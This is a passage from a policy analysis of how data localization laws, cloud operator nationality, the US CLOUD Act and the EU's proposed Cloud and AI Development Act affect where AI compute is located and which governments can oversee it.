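The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to its AI compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and most of these can't be large AI sites. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's main results count each opening equally, whether it is a campus with a million AI chips or a modest building full of bank records. Their model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of computing. They note that where advanced chips are scarce or under export controls, a transfer law could bring ordinary computing into a country but leave it as reliant as before on foreign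 frontier compute.

The study uses only each country's main personal-data law, so it also leaves out the sector rules that often contain explicit localization duties. Most adopters have laws about as strict as the GDPR, which allows transfers under certain conditions. Too few countries have stricter laws for the study to show much about a real ban, and it can't estimate level 6 separately. The effect of hard localization could therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

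Even a law that requires companies to process data inside a country doesn't require them to build data centres there. According to ECIPE's *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows*, a company can build one, switch to a local provider or leave the market. It may also still send the data abroad after the main processing is done. Russia adopted such a law in 2014, requiring companies to record, store and update Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside the country. A company that complies could send a copy abroad and train a model on it there, if no other rule prevents this.

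The quota model suggests that these laws would have little effect on frontier training, though this is an inference that Kässi and Lehdonvirta did not test. The effect depends on w, the share of the work that has to stay in one country. For a hospital's record system, that share might be close to 100 per cent. A frontier model learns from text, code and images from all over the world, much of it public, so the records that any single country requires to stay within its borders are probably a tiny part of the total. If a law required 1 per cent of a previously unrestricted training run to stay in one country, the price per unit in the example above would rise from 1 to 1.002, total compute would fall by 0.4 per cent, and 99 per cent of the work would stay wherever computing is cheapest.

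The real effect could be smaller still. The firm in the model has to comply, but a developer can leave the protected records out, or train the main AI model elsewhere and then adjust a copy inside the country using those records, which normally takes a small fraction of the computing. This reasoning would not hold if a government restricted most of the data a developer needs, or if an AI model were built chiefly from one country's material. It would also be weaker if developers came to depend heavily on what their users type, since privacy laws cover much of that.

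Localization affects inference more directly than training, and AI companies' products reflect this. A residency promise can cover where the provider stores a customer's data, where a model processes it, or where a developer trains on it. The regional services in *Beyond Training* cover where the model processes the data. They create demand for AI chips in the chosen region but give developers no reason to train there. A German hospital, for example, can buy regional processing for a model trained in Texas.

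Localization mostly affects inference, which current AI rules don't count. *Beyond Training* compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked Biden order and the emerging British code, and finds that all three use training thresholds and impose no duties on inference. It also argues that a developer can make up for a smaller training run by having the model do more work on each question. To the extent that this is true, a country that attracts inference chips gains computing power that can substitute for some training as well as run chatbots.

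### Where the largest clusters are

Frontier compute has stayed concentrated while data-transfer laws have spread. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). China was second, and former leaders such as Britain, Germany and Japan were marginal. Companies' share of global capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, with the gain coming mostly from public laboratories' share, so companies now decide where most of the machines go.

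Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which is current to October 2026, estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The 75 per cent figure covers large clusters and the 72 per cent figure covers chips in general, so the difference between them doesn't show that compute is dispersing. China's share is hard to measure. Epoch separately estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the country's computing power at the end of 2025.

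The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all American.

| Site | Owner | Place | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | New Albany, Ohio | 770,000 | 676 MW |
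| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Colossus 2 has nearly twice the computing capacity that was the record in May. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch's list is incomplete. In September its 86 sites accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, and it has since grown to 99 sites. The list may not include some large clusters, though a site the size of Colossus 2 would be hard to miss.

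More countries have some hardware suitable for advanced AI than have a frontier cluster. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres with the computing power for advanced AI development in only 32 countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the EU's share of high-performance AI compute below 5 per cent. They calculate that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together have less computing power than New Carlisle, and they know of no major operational AI cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

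National shares of AI compute are only a rough guide to where frontier training happens. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories. It expects the top laboratories to take a much larger share within a few years, so a handful of developers could soon have more influence over where AI compute is located.

### Why companies build where they do

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre, ran it for ten countries, and found that speed mattered most. They also estimated the cost of various setbacks for an American site worth about $10 billion over its life.

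| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The chips cost about the same everywhere and account for most of the spending, so differences in wages and land prices have little effect, but each month of delay postpones almost $200 million of revenue. Projects take an estimated average of 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, and they take longest in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

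The model is limited here because it relies mainly on public data, a 100-megawatt site is no longer big enough for frontier training, and the factors described don't include data law. It can show how large an effect such laws would need to have to rival the other factors, but it can't show that the laws don't matter.

Market analysts report a similar pattern. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) covers the sites of 21 large cloud and internet companies. Fifteen of the top 20 locations are in the United States, and the number elsewhere has fallen from seven to five in two years. Synergy says companies look for nearby customers, land, power, networks, financial incentives, political stability and a low risk of natural disasters, among other things, and that AI is making power more critical. Data law isn't on its list, although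 it could be part of "ease of doing business" or closeness to customers. Capacity in Texas grew by 71 per cent in a year, while Dublin and Amsterdam have slipped down the ranking because of local constraints. Both cities are under the GDPR, but any extra demand it brings them hasn't made up for those constraints.

A crude comparison of whole countries also gives no evidence that strict laws attract frontier compute. The United States is at level 0 on the revised scale and has nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute. The EU is at level 4 and has less than a twentieth, while China is at level 6 and has about a tenth. But America's lead has many other causes, and nobody can observe whether the EU would have had even less compute without the GDPR.

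In a calculation like that of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a localization law would count as extra revenue from customers who have to buy at home. To offset a one-year delay, the law would have to add more than $500 million to the value of a 100-megawatt site. That may be possible for a data centre that serves banks and hospitals in a big economy. A developer training one model for customers everywhere would gain much less, because the law doesn't tie those sales to where the model is trained.

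## Which governments have authority over a data centre

Localization laws may change which governments can give orders about the data centres that companies move or build, even if the frontier clusters stay where they are. A host country gains some authority over every new site. How much it gains, and whether another government loses any, depends largely on who runs the machines.

### Authority from location

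On the simplest view, the country where a data centre is located has authority over it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues start from this view in *Compute North vs. Compute South* and think this authority matters most for states that have neither jurisdiction over the leading developers, which the United States has, nor a market as important to those developers as the European Union's.

To see which states were in this position, the researchers examined the 187 cloud regions that six large American and Chinese providers offered in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that customers select by location. The researchers recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region and sorted countries by the best chip available there.

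| Group | Best chip on offer | Countries | What the host could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | H100 or A100 | 17 | Which models developers train there, and on what terms |
| Compute South | V100, from 2017 | 13 | Which AI systems companies run there |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Neither, as far as the public cloud goes |

These groups are only a rough guide to power over training. The census recorded whether a region offered a type of chip but not how many it had, which providers keep secret. Italy and Sweden belong to the Compute North because each had one region with A100s, a chip from 2020, so neither is likely to have had much influence over frontier training. A developer that disliked their conditions could also have trained its model elsewhere. Inference is harder to move when users need quick replies or the law requires their data to stay in the country. The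 power over inference that Lehdonvirta and colleagues assign to the Compute South may therefore be more dependable than the Compute North's power over training, and a localization law would strengthen it.

They also point out a gap in their own study, which took no account of the cloud companies' nationality.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines sovereignty at three levels: the location of the data centre, its operator and the maker of its chips. The paper is about sovereignty in general, but each level also corresponds to a different kind of oversight.

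| Level | Government with authority | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | Host country | License the site, inspect it or seize the machines |
| Nationality of the operator | Home country | Order the company to hand over records or turn a customer away |
| Nationality of the chip-maker | Usually the United States | Refuse to license a sale, or attach conditions to it |

A country can do well on one level and badly on the next. The new census added three European providers to the original six and found AI chips in 33 countries. But ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have them in data centres run by a domestic company. That result partly reflects the choice of companies. The census did not cover Indian or South Korean cloud providers, however many chips they had, and the researchers accept that smaller local firms may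 add meaningfully to the total.

Which level matters most depends on what a government wants, so Hawkins and colleagues don't rank them. For oversight, it also depends on timing. The chip-maker's government has most influence before the chips leave the country. Once the chips are running in a data centre abroad, the host country and the operator's home country can find out much more easily what they are being used for.

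### Who runs data centres outside the United States

The best evidence on the second level comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson et al., 2025). The researchers searched 193 countries with an AI tool, checked the results by hand, and found 775 data centre projects in 123 countries. These projects, which include planned sites as well as finished ones, represent a total investment of $360 billion. The data run to the third quarter of 2024. The study counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

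| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects, but nearly half by value and more than half of the AI investment. Confirmed domestic operators account for only 11 per cent of the total. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign operators' share of investment at about 53 per cent, but this seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Chinese operators outside China account for 1 per cent, so the foreign share is probably nearer 49 per cent and the domestic share nearer 15 per cent.

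The United States and China rarely compete for authority in the same country. American companies were the only identified source of operator-linked investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only one in eight. Only five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. In other countries, including India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, more than $10 billion of projects had no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

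The unknown operators are a serious gap. If the unknown 36 per cent were divided in the same way as the rest, the American share would rise from 48 to 75 per cent. Some projects were still being planned and may not have had an operator yet. The search may also have missed ordinary commercial sites, because the standard query given to the search tool was about "sovereign compute projects".

### How far American authority reaches

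Richardson and colleagues use these shares to estimate how much of the world's computing the US government could claim authority over. Let h be the share of computing that stands in the United States and s the share of the rest that American companies operate. Then the American reach is

R = h + (1 − h)s.

They take h as 0.54 and s as 0.48, which gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76 per cent. Using the 56 per cent share for AI projects as s instead gives 80 per cent.

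If localization laws shifted half of the American-operated investment abroad to local companies, s would fall to 0.24 and the reach to about 65 per cent. If they shifted all of it, the reach would fall to the 54 per cent on American soil.

However, the 54 per cent comes from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases*, which measures the megawatts, not the AI compute, of 19 large cloud and internet companies' data centres. Sites of this kind made up only 44 per cent of the world's data centre capacity a few months later, according to Synergy's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*.

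Epoch AI's estimate of 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China is a better starting point for AI. If American operators run none of China's share and 56 per cent of the remaining 18 per cent, the American total is about 82 per cent.

| American-operated investment abroad | Reach over all computing (54% in the US) | Reach over AI compute (72% in the US) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | 76% | 82% |
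| Half passes to local operators | 65% | 77% |
| All passes to local operators | 54% | 72% |

On these figures, if US operators lost half of their foreign business, the share of all computing under US authority would fall by 11 percentage points. The share of AI compute would fall by only five, because so much of it is already in the United States. The second column combines estimates from different years and methods, so the size of the gap between the columns is uncertain.

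Epoch AI attributes ownership of 71 per cent of the world's AI compute to five American companies. This figure counts their chips wherever they are located, and it excludes smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Investment is a weak proxy for the number of chips. A billion dollars spent on an AI data centre goes mostly on chips, but the same amount spent on a site for bank records or video might buy hardly any. Construction and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others, large buyers get discounts, and announced projects may never be built. About 12 per cent of the projects had already run into delays, cancellations or similar trouble. Many projects had no published value, which may be why other foreign operators account for 12 per cent of the projects but none of the investment. If American companies are more likely than others to publish large figures, weighting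 by value makes them look more dominant than they are.

Even a perfect count of chips would only measure governments' legal claims to authority, and a company that obeys a government's order may still not have the information the government wants. Richardson and colleagues count Equinix as an American operator, for example, but much of its business is renting space and power to customers who bring their own machines, so it may know little about what those customers are computing.

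Several companies may also come between the building and the user. Microsoft rents some computing power from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip ownership. The owner of the building, the company that sells the service and the customer could all have different nationalities. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from American cloud companies, but the US government can already give orders to both developers directly. Its authority over American cloud companies adds most when they rent chips to foreign customers, which is a much smaller part of frontier training today.

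### The CLOUD Act

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known example of a government obtaining data from foreign data centres through their operators. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the warrant did not extend to Ireland. Congress changed the law with the CLOUD Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

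Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* divides the Act into two parts. The first, in the text published by GovInfo, requires providers of communication or remote computing services to disclose messages and customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The second lets the US government sign agreements that allow each country's investigators to send orders directly to the other's companies. Britain and Australia have each signed one with the United States.

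The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that the Act restored the legal position from before the 2016 decision and did not bring any more companies under American jurisdiction. It also notes that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires every member to be able to compel providers on its territory to disclose data they control, wherever they keep it. The department has an interest in making the law sound routine, but its point about the treaty is fair. Other governments claim similar powers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention that China's National Intelligence Law may also apply to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

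A law for overseeing compute could work the same way, by placing a duty on the operator that covers every data centre it controls. The CLOUD Act itself would provide only a small part of that oversight. A record of who rented how many chips looks like the kind of customer information it covers, but investigators have to request it through legal process, usually in a particular criminal case. The Act doesn't require a cloud company to verify its customers' identities, log their chip use or report a large training run, so Congress would have to create those duties separately. The Act would also be of little use when a company like Meta trains its own models on its own machines, since there is no customer to ask about.

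### Adding an overseer or replacing one

The effect of a localization law on oversight depends on whether foreign companies may still run the data centres. When the American company that serves Brazilian hospitals moves the work to São Paulo itself, Brazil gains authority over the site and Washington can still demand the company's records, so the law has added an overseer. When Brazil also insists on a Brazilian operator, one government has replaced another. (If the service had been running in Ireland rather than Virginia, the first law would simply have put Brazil in Ireland's place as host, with the United States still in the background.)

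Compute-based oversight generally works better when the host government joins Washington as an overseer than when it replaces Washington, because two governments can check different things. Inspectors counting chips in São Paulo could find out whether the records the company gave Washington left anything out. This works only if the governments share what they find and neither forbids the company to answer the other. Replacing Washington isn't always a loss, since a capable host that shares its findings may learn more than Washington could from company records alone. It is a bigger problem when the host has few inspectors or doesn't want outsiders to know what is in its data centres.

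Many arrangements fall between the two. A local company may run the data centre with American software, or an American company may own it through a subsidiary with local staff, as with some European sovereign-cloud products. Under the CLOUD Act, the test would be whether the American company still controls the records, regardless of whose name the data centre carries.

### Whether using this authority would destroy it

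The United States could weaken its authority over foreign data centres by exercising it through the companies that operate them. A foreign government that sees American cloud companies being used to enforce American rules has a reason to replace them with local ones. Each replacement reduces the share of data centres run by American companies, and so reduces American reach. Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn more generally that home states could use their cloud companies to project power abroad.

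A 2025 essay published on The Republic of Agora reports that American providers supply 75 per cent of global cloud services and that more and more countries want controls that go well beyond having a local data centre. The EU's draft Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of requirements. According to Tech Policy Press, these set different standards for European ownership and localization depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

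So far, American operators have not lost much business overall. Most of the projects in Richardson and colleagues' data were announced between 2020 and 2024, after Congress had passed the CLOUD Act, and American companies still ran almost half of them by value. The five largest American owners' share of world AI compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. That increase includes what they built at home, so they may still have lost business in particular countries, but it suggests that concern about American law has not yet outweighed the need for American compute.

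Excluding foreign operators can also limit access to the computing power needed for frontier AI. ICLE's *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues that Europe would do better to use data protection law, defined national-security exceptions and procurement rules than to exclude providers by nationality. It describes the Western supply of chips and cloud services as the only one that can currently support frontier AI. This argument applies more strongly to large AI projects than to work a local provider can handle, such as storing a ministry's documents. A government could therefore exclude American companies from sensitive work first and keep renting from them for everything else.

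Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries, as it has done since the CLOUD Act. This might be easier for compute than for emails, because billing records are enough to estimate the size of a training run. A host might accept a request for those records more readily than a demand for its citizens' messages, especially if it also received the records.

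## The European Union

Data restrictions in the EU have mostly attracted regional cloud services, many of them American, rather than frontier compute. If such restrictions could attract frontier compute anywhere, they should have done so there, because the EU has a strict and widely copied privacy law, a large market and the legal power to inspect companies on its territory.

### Transfers abroad and localization at home

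The EU has no general law requiring companies to store data in Europe. The GDPR lets them send personal data abroad, and keep all of it there, if they have an accepted legal basis. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects data about as well as the EU does. Without one, a company can use contract clauses that the Commission has approved, or binding rules within its corporate group. There are also narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent.

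Under EU law, member states also can't stop most data from being stored or processed elsewhere in the EU. Regulation 2018/1807, which has applied since May 2019, forbids national rules that tie non-personal data to one country unless public security justifies them and they are proportionate. Regulators usually want data nearby so that they can get access to it, but under the regulation a company can't refuse an authority access on the ground that the data is processed in another member state. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the ban on localization rules into the Data Act.

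Any localization that EU law produces therefore keeps data within the Union rather than within a particular member state. A company that wants to keep German patients' records in Europe can usually store them in Finland, where power is cheaper, so the law does little to spread machines across the 27 member states.

### How doubt about American law keeps data in Europe

The legal basis for transfers to the United States has been unstable for over a decade. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first transatlantic arrangement, Safe Harbour, in October 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. The second judgment is known as Schrems II, after Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner behind both cases. The court found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy against it.

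The judges left the standard contract clauses in place, but a company using them now has to check whether the destination country's law lets the recipient honour them. If it doesn't, the company must add protections or stop sending the data. This is hard for a hospital or a small software firm, and even for big companies. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers made under the clauses.

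The Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023, after President Biden had used an executive order to limit surveillance and set up a body to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published in June, still treats the framework as part of the existing rules but says it does not remove concerns about dependence on foreign providers.

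A lawful data transfer can still be risky, because a judgment could remove its legal basis faster than a company could move its systems. Companies can reduce this risk by paying to keep data in Europe. In May 2021, ten months after the Schrems II judgment, Microsoft announced its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process European customers' data in the region. It completed the project in February 2025. No law required the commitment, and the timing suggests that the judgment influenced it, although Microsoft also had commercial reasons to offer what customers were asking for.

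Storing data in Europe doesn't put it beyond the reach of the US CLOUD Act if an American company runs the servers. European policy has therefore been shifting its focus from where data is stored to who owns the company holding it.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. According to its memorandum, European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold over 70 per cent. The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

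| Level | Machines and customer data | Staff | Foreign control of the provider | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the EU, unless the public body asks otherwise | No general location rule | Allowed | The provider itself, then a national authority |
| 2 | In the EU, though the public body can let data leave | In the EU | Allowed, with safeguards | An independent auditor, then a national authority |
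| 3 | As at level 2 | EU citizens in the EU | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country | As at level 2 |
| 4 | In the EU, with no exception for sensitive data | EU citizens in the EU | Forbidden | As at level 2 |

The proposal therefore sets rules on location at every level and on ownership at the top two. Level 2 is meant to provide the benefits of European ownership without requiring it. An American company could qualify if it showed that the US government could not access customer data, disrupt the service or make the company enforce foreign sanctions that have no basis in European law. It isn't obvious how a company bound by the CLOUD Act could prove that its government cannot access the data. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, but an AI model normally has to work on readable data. S&P Global describes confidential computing, which protects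 data inside a sealed part of the processor, as a more complete solution, but one that adds complexity and is not available everywhere.

The exception at level 3 has strict conditions. The foreign country must have an adequacy decision, an open cloud market and equivalent access to its own public contracts. It must have no measures that could force a provider to break the EU's rules on foreign access to non-personal data, cut off a service or apply sanctions that European law doesn't recognise. It must also have no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would probably struggle to meet several of these conditions. Either its sanctions law or its export controls on advanced chips might be enough to exclude it.

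Yet the annex's criteria leave out hardware. A provider that is European-owned, employs only EU citizens and controls its own software could still run entirely on Nvidia chips. Of the three levels of compute sovereignty that Hawkins and colleagues describe, the Act would regulate the first two and leave the third, hardware, to the US government. A separate provision would require public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services to give some credit for European hardware, but this credit must not decide who wins the contract.

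The Act's reach is also limited because its purchasing rules would cover only public bodies. Member states would assess which public activities help to preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, defence and policing, and the bodies responsible for them would have to buy services at level 2 or above. Other public bodies would need only level 1. A public buyer could depart from the rules if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids or if the cost would be disproportionate. Private companies would face no duty at first, though the Commission could later require some in critical sectors to assess and reduce their risks.

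These rules would not oblige developers to train models in Europe, because they cover cloud services that government bodies buy, and a training run by OpenAI or Mistral is not such a service. They would mainly affect inference, such as a police force using a model to search its case files. From level 2 upwards, however, nobody could use data generated by the service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates, which would keep European government data out of American training runs.

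The part of the Act most likely to attract large AI sites concerns permits, not data. It would require member states to designate zones where data centres get a permit decision within 12 months, with the aim of at least tripling EU capacity in five to seven years. Faster permits would address delay, the costliest setback in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model.

### What may change before it becomes law

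The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a research briefing updated on 18 November, reports that several European organisations support it while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in whether it becomes law. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty framework will be one of their main points of disagreement.

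They could push it in either direction. The MEPs quoted in Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* describes European telecoms companies objecting to mandatory rules for private operators of critical services, so Parliament's draft report seems to go further than the Commission. If the mandatory rules survived, banks and power companies might have to change providers, and demand for European-run computing would be much larger. But LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) said in late November that the advantage the draft gives European providers could well disappear from the final text.

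Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strong or too weak. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, argues that it is too strong on behalf of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, concludes that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign companies as a matter of information security. The text seems to support the second criticism more. The proposal's effect depends largely on how many activities governments assign to levels 3 and 4, and a government that wants to keep its American provider can choose level 2 unless the Commission overrules it.

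The effects would also take time. The Act would apply a year after entering into force, when the first risk assessments would also be due, and public bodies would then have up to 12 months to change provider. If the two institutions agreed in early 2027, some ministries would still be changing provider in 2029.

### Certification and procurement in the meantime

Europe has argued over the same question in cybersecurity certification for years. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been drafting a certification scheme for cloud services, the EUCS. Earlier drafts would have required providers at the highest level to have their headquarters in the EU and be protected from foreign law. A March 2024 draft dropped both requirements. In its memorandum, the Commission confirms that the EU has not adopted the scheme and argues that sovereignty rules do not belong in technical certification. The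 new Act would use the EUCS, once it exists, as proof of cybersecurity and deal with ownership separately.

National schemes differ. France's SecNumCloud certificate requires data to stay in the EU and limits non-European shareholders to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. Germany's C5 standard requires providers to disclose where they process data and whose law they are under, but does not restrict who owns them. The Commission has also begun to consider sovereignty in its own purchasing, and its October 2025 tender for up to €180 million of cloud services scored bidders on it.

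### Who runs the sovereign clouds

American companies have responded with cloud services for European customers that are more independent of their American headquarters. Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. Microsoft sells a version of its ordinary cloud in which staff in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers outside Europe. In France, local companies run clouds on American software. Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's software, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's.

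| Service | Who employs the staff | Who holds the encryption keys | Who owns the operator | Highest assurance level it might reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German companies | The customer, usually through Amazon's key service | Amazon | 2 |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | The customer, on its own hardware if it wishes | Microsoft | 1, or 2 if all support moved to the EU |
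| S3NS | S3NS | S3NS or the customer | Thales, as majority owner | 3 |
| Bleu | Bleu | Bleu or the customer | Orange and Capgemini | 3 |
| OVHcloud | OVHcloud | OVHcloud or the customer | Mainly its founding family | 4, if its software qualifies |

The last column is an estimate based on the draft criteria. The French ventures would probably fall short of level 4, which rules out foreign control over software development, because Google and Microsoft write the software they use. Even level 3 isn't certain, since auditors would look for influence through commercial links as well as shareholdings.

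The first two rows show that the staffing and the keys change little about legal authority. Amazon's German companies have European managers and staff, but Amazon still owns them, so an American court could ask whether the parent controls their records. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether the company could guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux said under oath that it could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened.

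S3NS and Bleu matter more for oversight because the US government would have no parent company it could order to hand over their customer records. It would lose its easiest way of finding out who was using the services. It would keep some leverage over whether they ran, because it could still restrict their supply of chips and perhaps of software updates.

### AI clusters and gigafactories

A sovereign cloud can run entirely on ordinary servers, so these services are weak evidence of AI compute. The AI clusters that Europeans have built or announced are small by current American standards.

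| Site or programme | Who runs it | AI chips | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | A public research centre, for the EU's supercomputing body | About 24,000 | Inaugurated September 2025 |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | Deutsche Telekom | Up to 10,000 | Planned for early 2026 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale, for Microsoft | About 12,600 | Planned from early 2026 |
| Mistral's cluster, south of Paris | Mistral | 18,000 in its first phase | Announced June 2025 |
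| AI gigafactories | Public-private partnerships | About 100,000 each | Announced February 2025 |

The organisations announced these figures, and the chips come from different generations. JUPITER's chips are roughly equal to H100s for this purpose, so it has less than 2 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

The EU is trying to close the gap with gigafactories. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, each with about four times as many chips as the "AI factories" it was already attaching to public supercomputers. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 member states. But subsidised chips attract interest easily, and large AI sites take around two years from approval to operation even in the fastest countries. A gigafactory approved at the end of 2026 would probably open in late 2028 or later.

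If each chip matched two and a half H100s, which is about right for Nvidia's 2025 generation, five gigafactories would together have 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 alone already has more than that. Newer chips would raise the total, but American companies will be buying them too.

European officials would have unusually good access to the gigafactories because public funding, rather than any rule on data, gives them a say in who uses the machines. The draft Act would add to this access through "frontier AI priority projects", in which at least three member states pool computing time and the EU matches their contribution as far as its capacity allows. Public authorities would know about a project's training run because they had allocated the chips for it.

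### What European officials can already see

The EU created a register of data centres to save energy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand have had to report to a European database every year since September 2024. Data centres used only for defence and civil protection are exempt.

The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to cover any serious AI cluster. That much power would run only about 400 to 600 H100-equivalents, based on the ratios of power to computing that Epoch AI gives for New Carlisle and Colossus 2. A frontier training cluster would be well over a hundred times larger.

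Operators report each site's name, owner, operator and municipality, when it opened, its floor area and its installed computing power. They also report its energy and water use, its waste heat, and measures of server capacity, storage and data traffic. They do not have to report how many AI chips the site has or which chip models it uses, and they don't name its customers. The public sees totals by country or for the whole EU, while the figures for individual sites stay confidential.

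An official who can read the individual entries could still infer that a site drawing 100 megawatts with little storage is probably not holding bank records. But the official couldn't tell from the register whether the site is used for training or inference, or whether one customer is renting chips at four sites.

The Cloud and AI Development Act could produce much better records for the services it covers. To win recognition above level 1, a provider would have to satisfy an auditor. The annex suggests evidence such as the street address of every facility, records identifying each server and its location, purchase invoices, and a list of owners up to the ultimate owners. The provider would submit this evidence to a national authority, which would share it with its counterparts in the other member states for a 60-day review. The procedure would come close to tracking AI chips, though it was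 not designed for that purpose.

Two restrictions would limit how useful this is. The authority could demand information and inspect premises only for the purposes of the sovereignty rules, so it couldn't use these powers to search for unreported training runs. Also, only the member state where the provider has its main establishment could enforce the rules, so hosting a data centre would not by itself give a member state this authority over it. If a provider based in Ireland ran a site in Spain, the Spanish authority would have to ask the Irish authority to investigate and could wait two months for an answer.

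The draft would also make some records harder for outsiders to get. Its definition of customer data can include logs of who used a service, when and for what, and that data would have to stay in the EU unless the public body agreed to a transfer. This would affect only public-sector customers, who are unlikely to be training a dangerous model in secret. Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act, which set wider limits on handing records to foreign governments, matter more for customer checks.

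### Little frontier compute, and authority mostly added

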